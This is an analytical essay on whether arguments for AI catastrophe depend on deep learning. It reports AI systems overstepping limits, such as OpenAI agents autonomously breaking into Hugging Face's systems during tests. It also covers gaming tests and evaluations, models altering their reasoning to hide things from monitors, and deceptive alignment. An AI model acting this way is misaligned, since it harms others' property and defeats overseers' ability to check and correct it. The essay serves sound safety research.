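A system with a wrong goal does the most damage when it can find new ways to pursue that goal. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce such a system. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its human designer did the searching.

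Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the network it finds also searches for good plans, that network is a second optimiser, and nobody wrote its objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but produced human brains that plan for other things and can decide against having children. They offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen.

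Their reason for expecting learned optimisers is a small calculation. It measures selection effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let P be the total effort that training supplies, and N the number of situations the system will face, each of which needs a different policy. Let x be the effort that the finished system spends searching for itself in each situation. Training must spend f(x) to find a system that can search that well, and it spreads what remains over all N situations. The effort that goes into each situation is therefore

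(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that training can apply P = 1,000 bits of optimization in total, and that finding a system that can search with 50 bits in each situation uses 500 of them. If there are five situations, a system that never searches gets 1,000 / 5 = 200 bits in each, while the searching system gets only 500 / 5 + 50 = 150. If there are 100 situations, they get 10 and 55 bits. Training should therefore favour the system that searches if the world is varied enough.

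The calculation is crude, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, but nothing in it is specific to neural networks. Their point about compression is not specific to neural networks either. A general routine for solving mazes is shorter than turn-by-turn directions for one long maze, so a method that looks for compact solutions might find a routine that solves every maze, even if it trained on only one.

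Architecture and training method still affect whether a learned optimiser appears. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a learned optimiser. A method that searches for the shortest program that solves a task is more likely to find one. Practical methods such as genetic algorithms and gradient descent move by small improvements, so they may never reach a planner that is useless until most of it is in place. Evolution also had to fit the plan for a brain into DNA, which may have favoured compact, general solutions, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. Some methods without deep networks could therefore be more likely than deep learning to produce learned optimisers.

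Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons but no demonstrations, and in 2019 they thought no existing system contained a dangerous learned optimiser. They also assumed that internal search leads to coherent goals, and said this assumption needed more work.

### Abilities that nobody planned

A developer who trains a larger network on more data does not choose which skills it will gain. Ngo and colleagues warn that new behaviours could appear with little notice. Safety tests on one model may then miss what its successor can do.

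Someone who adds rules for diagnosing eye disease to a hand-written system expects it to diagnose eye disease, although many rules together can still have surprising effects. Program search falls between hand-written rules and deep learning. If a searcher tries every program in order of length, each doubling of computing power lets it reach programs only one bit longer. That progress is predictable, but nobody knows in advance what the next program will be able to do. The argument about unplanned abilities therefore applies to any general learner that improves with more computing power or data, and it is strongest for those that improve quickly.

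### Good behaviour only under test

A system that can recognise a test might behave well only until the test is over. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the danger of a model that cooperates in testing but gathers login credentials or resists shutdown in real use. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an extreme version, deceptive alignment, in which a system satisfies the training objective only to pursue a different goal of its own.

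Today's language models often write that they might be undergoing a test. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote this in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one particular test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This doesn't prove that models change their behaviour during tests, but it shows that they have the information they would need to do so.

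Systems other than neural networks can also behave differently when they are being tested. Ngo and colleagues mention self-copying computer programs that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. A system only needs to be able to tell a test from real use and to gain from acting differently. A capable symbolic planner whose world model included its testers would meet both conditions if its goal conflicted with theirs, though the testers could also look up its goal.

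| Argument | Feature it relies on | Other systems that could share it | Systems that avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the system | Great size and parts that no person chose | Programs bred by genetic algorithms; very large fitted Bayesian networks | Small sets of hand-written rules |
| Training rewards what looks good | Learning from fallible judges | Any learner that people score | Planners with a hand-written goal, which may still be a bad one |
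| Goal misgeneralisation | A goal inferred from ambiguous examples | Program induction | Planners with a hand-written goal |
| Learned optimisation | A search over a rich set of programs, for varied tasks | Genetic algorithms; searches for the shortest program | Lookup tables |
| Unplanned abilities | General learning that improves with more computing power or data | Program searchers | Rule systems that people extend by hand |
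| Good behaviour only under test | The ability to recognise a test, and a reason to act differently | Evolved programs; planners that model their testers | Systems with no information about their testing |

The systems in the last column are mostly too limited to be AGI. A lookup table can't handle new situations, and no team has managed to write down everything a general intelligence would need to know. An AGI without deep networks would probably have to learn most of its knowledge, which would bring back some of the problems in the table. The most plausible exception is a system that learns its world model but takes its goal from a programmer. It would avoid the problems of learned goals, but it would depend entirely on how well the programmer wrote the goal.

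### What the high estimates rest on

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published a satirical chapter whose narrator imagines self-repairing, self-reproducing machines displacing humanity. *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reprinted the chapter and started an argument about whether modern fears of AI depend on deep learning.

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that catastrophe is likely, argued that if a Victorian could anticipate the core worry, the technical details of today's systems can't be its main support. Another participant replied that the main arguments were never presented as resting on those details. Barnett then pointed to the announcement of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Barnett took this to mean that deep learning was the main source of their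 confidence. He distinguished the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe from the belief that it probably will, and argued that if abstract reasoning justified a 5 per cent risk and evidence from deep learning raised it to 95 per cent, most of the concern came from deep learning.

Garrett Baker answered that Yudkowsky had made the same arguments long before deep learning became dominant. Baker searched Arbital, a site that hosts much of this older writing, and found two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". Baker also separated the chance that AGI arrives soon from the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent if AGI arrives within 20 years. If progress in deep learning raises their estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in that time from 10 to 90 per cent, their estimate of the risk over those 20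 years rises from 8 to 72 per cent, even though they think AGI is no more dangerous than before.

Barnett replied that people had always expected AGI eventually, so an earlier date doesn't by itself justify a higher estimate of overall risk. He concluded that the shorter timeline must matter because it implies a riskier method. But a shorter timeline could also matter because it leaves less time for safety research and laws, which would raise the risk from AGI of any design.

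Barnett shows that the announcement's confident prediction is limited to certain methods and doesn't directly cover an AGI made in a very different way. But the limiting phrase doesn't reveal the reasons for the prediction, and a book announcement is weak evidence of how two people reached their views. Baker shows that the arguments are older than the technology, but the search results measure the vocabulary of one website, not what persuaded anyone that catastrophe was probable.

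Another participant in *AI Doomerism in 1879* offered a reading that fits both sets of facts. In this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a good outcome requires a detailed theory of how to express human values in a form that a machine can optimise, and that deep learning is on course to deliver superhuman ability before anyone has that theory. Intelligent aliens would be dangerous for similar reasons. If this reading is right, the worry extends to any method that produces ability without understanding, such as evolving computer programs by selection, but is weaker for an AGI built from parts its designers understood. The reading also fits Yudkowsky's older complaint that neural networks are too opaque to make safe, compared with systems designed for mathematical analysis.

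### Whether deep learning lowers the risk

Deep learning may also have made AI safer than the older arguments assumed. As Thorstad's cancer example suggested, language models learn ideas such as fairness and consent from human writing, even though nobody has managed to define them in code. Networks can also arrive at human ideas without human text. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use, including king safety.

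However, a system can understand moral ideas without caring about them, and human writing also describes how companies train and test AI. A 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of the questions Ngo and colleagues gave it about its nature and training. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system that learns to predict people may have to reproduce something like human planning, including human motives. A theorem prover trained on no text would lack both the moral ideas and the knowledge about its testers.

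The other supposed advantage is that language models write out much of their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An early version of GPT-4 wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and then told a person that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Anyone who read the reasoning could have anticipated the lie. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Saxe, Shlegeris et al., 2025) called such reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile and that monitors would still miss some misbehaviour.

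Evidence from 2026 supports the warning. OpenAI measures how often a model can alter its written reasoning when instructed to, because a model that can do so might also hide things from a monitor. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the rate was 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, on reasoning of moderate length. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and a large OpenAI team found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Better text prediction and some architectural changes also let models solve more problems without writing anything down. The team considers its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests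 models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Even when a monitor can read a model's written reasoning, that reasoning may mislead it. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation. It missed 51 per cent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the result, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

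The readable reasoning of language models is a real but shrinking safety advantage, and it comes from a particular way of using deep networks. A deep network that passed long lists of numbers from one step to the next, with no words in between, would leave no readable reasoning. A symbolic planner might leave a better record than any language model, because its list of the plans it considered would record the actual search. Language models are safer in this respect than a capable system that leaves no readable record, but they may not be safer than every alternative.

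### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during safety tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models did this autonomously. Christiano and Wiblin describe agents that ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation, and compare the sequence of events to an attempted AI takeover. But they say the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

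Some of the lessons depend on how OpenAI made the agents. If Christiano is right that training leads models to pursue high scores, the agents' motive came from training, and the developers could not have found it by reading the weights. The agents' broad skills also came from training, so no programmer had to write instructions for breaking into this particular company.

Other lessons depend only on a system pursuing a goal. A symbolic planner told to maximise a test score could come up with a similar plan if its world model included the machine that keeps the score, its actions included ways of breaking into computers, and its objective gave no weight to other people's property. Strict limits on what a system can access during testing would matter just as much for that planner as for a language model.

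One incident can't show how much each cause contributed. Language models have read many accounts of hacking, so the agents may partly have been following familiar patterns instead of planning towards a score. An engineer with a readable planner could rule out that explanation by inspecting its search. The engineer could also check before the test whether the planner's objective penalised breaking into outside systems, but only if they had thought of that possibility.

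## Unintended behaviour in programs without deep networks

A symbolic planner that breaks into a computer to raise its test score is hypothetical, but for more than 40 years researchers have seen much simpler programs engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. Many of the recorded cases come from evolutionary algorithms, such as genetic algorithms. These algorithms score candidates with a formula called the fitness function and copy and mutate them, in a cycle that may run for hundreds or thousands of generations. The candidates may be programs, circuits or the bodies of simulated animals.

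### Simulated creatures

Researchers mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) published 32 of them with the help of the people involved. One of the oldest dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of connected blocks. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

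Small neural networks did control the creatures' joints, but they were not deep. The trick depended on body shape, since a tall, rigid tower that starts off balance will fall over without a controller.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to measuring how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, which gave a motionless tower no credit. The new winners had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They scored almost ten times better by kicking off, falling head first and swinging the foot of the pole into the air. Krcah found out why they scored so well only by watching them move.

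### Program repair

GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software, evolves changes to a program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another project, programs had a limit on processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, since a sleeping program uses none.

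In a third experiment, each program's score depended on how closely its output matched the right answers, which the researchers kept in text files. One candidate program deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare the outputs with, and it gave perfect marks to that candidate and to others in the population, although they were still broken.

GenProg's deletion of the files resembles the scenario Cohen and colleagues warned about, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. But GenProg had no model of the tests and no plan to interfere with them. A random change deleted the files, and the scoring rule rewarded the result. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument would also foresee that people might restore the files and would act to stop them. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers fixed all three problems by changing the fitness function or forbidding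 certain behaviour.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

In an experiment by Charles Ofria, self-copying programs stopped an unwanted behaviour during evaluation. Ofria was studying how such programs cope with frequent mutations and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant faster than its parent.

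Copying speeds held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, but speeds continued to rise. Some programs now carried out the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, so one that did them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

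The test deleted fast copiers that looked fast and spared fast copiers that looked slow, so it selected for concealment even though no program intended to deceive anyone. Christiano describes a similar effect in language models when developers penalise the cheating they catch. Ofria's experiment shows that this effect can occur in short programs with no neural network.

### Evolved circuits

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical electronic circuits from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. They describe the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). The circuits were supposed to oscillate, producing a steady signal that repeats 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so an algorithm that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output,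 even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the formula was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two thousandths of a second. The constant k made a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal worth 3 points on top of its strength. A steady signal at 20 kHz would earn 2.4 points. The formula ignores where the signal comes from.

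Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably. They acted as radio receivers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to score well.

Bird and Layzell also struggled to explain the circuits that did work. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent, and a simulated copy did not oscillate. Some circuits stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that the researchers used to observe them.

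Adrian Thompson had earlier met the same difficulty with a circuit that did exactly what it was meant to do. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a reconfigurable chip, whose settings determine what each cell does and how the cells connect. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a block of 100 cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. Fitness was the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to calibrate this formula so that circuits that copied the input to the output scored zero. Without the correction, small measurement effects gave those useless circuits scores high enough that the algorithm got stuck on them.

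After about 4,100 generations the best circuit performed the task without visible errors. Only 32 cells contributed. Some had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. Thompson suggested that these cells affected the circuit through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but could not say which.

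The circuit was less fragile than later accounts made it sound. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution and made brief errors outside it, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit from the same population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there.

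Thompson's circuit is evidence about opacity rather than specification gaming. Large networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, but this circuit was hard to understand even though it had only 32 working parts and a complete wiring diagram. Engineers can usually understand a circuit because they divide it into modules and restrict how the modules interact. Evolution did neither, so the circuit relied on some interactions that the diagram left out and that a proof based on the diagram would have missed.

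### Eurisko

Eurisko used no neural network and little random mutation. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave it explicit rules for discovery, such as generalising an operation that often succeeds. Eurisko applied these rules to subjects including mathematics and chip design, and used them to create new rules. It gave each rule a worth between 0 and 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been.

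Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first rules the program created soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see at first why it scored so high. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it shared credit for work it had not done. Such behaviour was difficult to prevent because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it. Another rule recommended deleting every rule that Eurisko had created, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

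Eurisko also designed fleets for a space-combat game with hundreds of pages of rules. The game's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 very large ships, and most opponents at a national tournament in 1981 brought about 20 large ones. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, and won, partly through loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The designers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

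The loopholes helped Lenat win the tournament, as he wanted, and were a failure only for the organisers, who wanted the rules to reward plausible fleets. Lenat also helped Eurisko win. He reviewed its work after about every 12 hours of computing, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones, and estimated that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent.

### Pausing Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy* (2013), by Tom Murphy, presents a program that plays Nintendo games without being given a description of them. The program uses a short recording of a person playing to look for values in the console's memory that tend to rise as the player makes progress. These might be the level number and then the position on the screen, with position compared only when the level numbers are equal. The program then uses an emulator, a software copy of the console, to search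 for sequences of button presses that increase these values.

The method did well on several games, including Super Mario Bros. In Tetris, as the story is usually told, the program paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused. This is unsurprising given the method, because a paused game's memory barely changes, so the values the program was trying to raise could not fall, whereas playing on led to a loss. The program only needed to compare the results of different button presses, not to understand losing.

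### Why the same thing keeps happening

All the cases of specification gaming combine a search through many candidates with a measure that captures only part of what people want. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Suppose that one random candidate in a million solves a problem properly and one in a thousand exploits a flaw in the measure. A search that tries candidates at random and stops at the first high score will end with the flaw 99.9 per cent of the time. A researcher who tried only ten candidates would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, so the measure might look sound. With 10,000 candidates, finding it is almost certain. A stronger search will therefore find flaws that a weaker one would miss, unless someone also improves the measure.

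A search can produce unintended behaviour even if it isn't evolutionary and its candidates aren't neural networks. Murphy's program searched through button presses, and Eurisko searched through rules and fleet designs. Modern program induction has the same problem, as the maze with red doors showed.

### How far the evidence goes

These cases support the premise that a system's objective can differ from what its designers want, whatever the system is made of. They are the strongest evidence for what Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem, the mismatch between the stated objective and the intended one. They are weaker evidence about systems that have goals of their own. The algorithm selected for speed and kept a creature that falls over, but the creature itself was not trying to go fast.

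The evidence also comes from a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and researchers had little reason to submit experiments that went as planned. Their informed opinion is that this mismatch is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

All these systems were narrow, so they provide no evidence about whether an AGI would be more capable than people, plan with a model of its operators or find power useful. Eurisko came closest to self-improvement, but Lenat reports that its attempts to change its own control code always caused bugs. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that Eurisko's predecessor had raised hopes of automated super-mathematicians and that none had appeared.

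The record is fairly encouraging on whether people could correct a misbehaving system. Researchers fixed most of the faults, and no program acted to prevent a repair. Ofria's programs kept getting round the tests only because new variants survived each change, and none of them anticipated the next one. Lenat's protected code worked against rules that could not look for a way round it, so it is weak evidence that such protection would work against a system that could.

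Correction also depended on someone noticing the fault. When Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, the results scored very highly on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with experience of such data could accept them. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. They could reject both answers because they knew enough physics to see they were impossible.

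## Brain-inspired networks with few layers

The human brain has general ability, unlike evolved creatures, Eurisko and the Tetris program, so some researchers hope to reach AGI by copying its principles. Several of them argue that the brain does much of its processing in only a few stages, whereas signals in a leading language model pass through dozens of layers. An AGI built on their ideas might have few layers too, so it matters what such a network can compute.

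### What depth adds

A network with one hidden layer has a single row of units between its inputs and its output. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that such a network, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function (one whose value never jumps) as closely as anyone likes over a limited range of inputs. The proof doesn't limit how many units this could take, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights.

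The number can be enormous. Take units of a common kind, which output their total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them can draw a tent, a line that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1:

tent(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 1/2)

If a second layer applies the same formula to the result, the line becomes two tents side by side, made of four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so 20 layers with two units each produce 2²⁰ pieces, or 1,048,576. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add at most one bend to the line, so that network would need at least 1,048,575 units to produce the same line as the deep network's 40. Even a rough copy would need that many, because any line that always stays less than 1/2 away from the target has to cross the halfway height once for every piece of the target,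 which takes at least as many pieces.

A network with loops can avoid this problem. If the two units feed their result back into themselves until they have applied the formula 20 times, they draw the same million pieces. The network has only one layer, but laid out step by step in time it is identical to the 20-layer network, with the same weights at every step. It reuses the same two units at each step, while the deep network needs extra units for each layer. The brain is full of loops, so a shallow layout would not by itself stop a brain-like machine from being capable. However, a task that must finish quickly leaves time for only a few passes round the loop.

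### The shallow brain hypothesis

The designers of early deep networks took some of their inspiration from anatomy. *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* recounts that researchers had traced the connections between areas of the primate cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and found what looked like a deep hierarchy. Each visual area seemed to pass its results up to the next, much as the layers of a deep network do.

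In 2023 Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru argued that this picture leaves out much of the brain's wiring. Their shallow brain hypothesis holds that important fast functions, in both thinking and movement, may depend mainly on short, direct paths between the cortex and the structures beneath it. These paths run in parallel with the slower chain from one cortical area to the next. According to *Imagination vs. routines*, a paper on culture and the predictive brain that summarises the hypothesis, even the first cortical areas to receive signals from the senses connect directly to the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem. Every cortical area also receives signals from beneath the cortex.

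For example, a person might start to duck from a flying ball before the slower chain has identified it. In a strictly hierarchical brain, the signal would have to pass through stages that detect edges, shapes and objects before the brain could choose a movement.

The hypothesis is compatible with the existence of the hierarchy, but it conflicts with models in which higher areas build up abstract features in sequence. These include the usual versions of predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The direct connections have good anatomical support, but the claim that they do most of the fast processing is not yet well supported. *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, which builds on the hypothesis, describes it as unproven both experimentally and computationally.

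The layers of a deep network correspond more closely to successive areas of cortex than to the six or so layers of different cell types within each area. The hypothesis is about the number of areas a signal has to pass through. If it is right, the brain is evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a long chain of processing stages for much of its work. The hypothesis doesn't settle what each area computes or how it learns.

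### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, bases his answer on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the mammalian cortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. A column is a small group of neighbouring neurons that share inputs and are densely connected. If every column runs the same learning method, then seeing, touching, language and abstract thought all come from one method applied to different inputs.

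Hawkins argues that each column learns complete models of objects, unlike a unit in the early layers of a deep network. A column senses only a tiny patch at a time, but it can learn a whole object by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves. A column that receives input from a fingertip can learn a mug's shape as the finger slides around it. The column records each sensation in a reference frame, a system of coordinates fixed to the object, so the handle's recorded position relative to the rim stays the same however the mug turns.

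The cortex would then contain thousands of overlapping models of a mug, which gives the theory its name. Columns that sense different parts of the mug settle on one interpretation by voting. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) extends the same principle to all discrete concepts, including abstract ones in society and mathematics. The extension to abstract concepts is the boldest part of the theory, and the theory's relevance to AGI depends on it.

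### How Monty works

Clay and colleagues describe the first computer system built on the theory and name it Monty, after Mountcastle. It does not simulate neurons. A sensor module turns raw data into a location, an orientation and a few features such as colour. A learning module stands in for a cortical column and stores models of objects. A motor system moves the sensors. All of them exchange messages in one format, so engineers can add modules without redesigning the rest.

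Monty learns an object by moving a sensor over it and immediately storing each point's position, surface orientation and colour. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the simplest form of Hebbian learning, in which links form between neurons that are active together. Gradient descent adjusts weights throughout a network, so a network that trains on new material can lose what it learned before. Monty instead adds points to one object's model without changing the others.

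To recognise an object, a learning module keeps thousands of hypotheses at the same time. Each consists of

(object, rotation of the object, location on the object, evidence score).

Suppose the sensor moves 3 centimetres straight up. If the object is an upright mug, the sensor should now be 3 centimetres higher on its side, but if the mug is lying down, the sensor has moved across its body. For each hypothesis, the module rotates the movement to match the object's supposed orientation, looks up the stored points near the new location and compares them with what the sensor detects. A matching surface raises the hypothesis's score and a mismatch lowers it. A matching colour can also raise the score, but a wrong colour never lowers it, so Monty can still recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour. Monty stops when the best hypothesis leads every other by a set margin, or after 500 steps.

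Monty can also choose movements that help it decide between possible objects. It takes the two most likely objects, aligns their models, finds the point on the most likely one that is farthest from the other model, and moves the sensor there. If the most likely object is a mug and the other is a soup can, that point is on the mug's handle. This is a simple case of planning with a world model, because the choice of movement depends on what the model predicts the sensor would find.

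Voting lets several modules share evidence instead of moving to gather it. Suppose one finger touches what may be the rim of a mug and another touches something 6 centimetres away. The first finger's module calculates where on the mug the second finger should be if its hypothesis is right, and sends that location as its vote. The vote supports the second module's hypothesis that it is touching a handle if the location is on the handle, but not if it is in empty space. Sensing something mug-like is therefore not enough for two modules to agree.

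### What Monty can and cannot do

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Before the main tests, Monty saw each object in 14 rotations and received its name and position while it learned. The table shows the results for a camera-like sensor that turned to look around an object and could also jump to a new position to test a hypothesis. The rotation errors cover only objects that Monty identified correctly.

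| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen during learning | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New, random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing at random would identify about 1.3 per cent of objects. The result with blue objects is the most informative, because deep networks that recognise images tend to rely on texture more than shape. Monty relied mostly on shape, and when Leadholm and colleagues compared its scores for ten objects, the cutlery, boxes and cups fell into separate groups. The rotation figures slightly overstate Monty's accuracy, because when it can't distinguish several rotations of a symmetrical object, such as a plain can, the researchers count the one closest to the truth. They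 checked that these rotations did look alike.

Monty also learned from little data. After eight views of each object, or about 600 examples in total, it identified 88 per cent of the objects in new rotations, though its estimates of the rotation were still off by 46 degrees on average. Adding modules that vote reduced the number of steps it needed and left accuracy about the same. Choosing movements to test hypotheses helped less. With a finger-like sensor that already followed edges and curves, this raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

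The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process images. Most comparisons used a transformer that had trained on 14 million pictures and then learned the same objects from the same rotations as Monty. The researchers report that Monty compares favourably in learning quickly, continually and with little computation, but say their main purpose was not to argue that Monty in its current form beats every other learning system.

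These results fall far short of general ability. The objects appeared one at a time, in a simulation where Monty could jump its sensor straight to any point. Clay and colleagues list long-term goals for such systems, including recognising a crumpled T-shirt, modelling how people move, using tools to reach goals, understanding language and modelling other minds. The experiments on household objects cover only the easier goals, such as recognising objects from any angle and coping with noise. They give almost no evidence on whether reference frames would work for a legal argument or a scientific theory.

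Monty is not a deep learning system, because its competence comes from stored points and explicit comparisons. An engineer can display its model of a mug and recognize the mug. Future versions may be harder to inspect, because Clay and colleagues say they may later replace such parts with "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components". Monty also gives no cause for alarm, because its world model contains household objects but no people or off switch, and it plans only to find out what it is touching.

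### Why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, thinks that someone will eventually find the cortex's learning method and that AI built on it will be far more dangerous than today's language models. His main evidence that the method exists is the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that the cortex is roughly one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from chimpanzees' ancestors. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which our ancestors did not need on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

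Byrnes expects that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, however much developers improve them. *Foom & Doom 1* states this belief without arguing for it, and predates GPT-6 Astra by more than a year. The case for danger does not depend on this belief, because a brain-like AGI could be dangerous even if language models reached AGI first.

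Several readers disputed the case for the algorithm itself. One pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes accepts that nobody knows how the cortex works. He says that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another and that the simulations are toys with no practical use. But he compares the missing idea to the proof of a famous conjecture, which can be short and elegant and still take generations to find. His better example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

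The reply shows that a simple algorithm could take a long time to find. It gives no reason to think that we are close to finding one, and one may not exist. Hawkins's results don't settle the question, because recognising 77 objects is the kind of limited success that Byrnes calls a toy.

Another reader objected that deep learning may already have found most of what matters, quoting Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who said that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than architecture. If Millidge is right, brain-like AGI would closely resemble today's systems, and much of the evidence about how deep networks go wrong would apply to it directly, whereas little of it would if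 Byrnes is right.

### A learner and a judge

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex and several supporting structures, including the hippocampus. It is useless at birth and becomes competent by learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and seek company. It supplies reward, and genes specify its basic rules.

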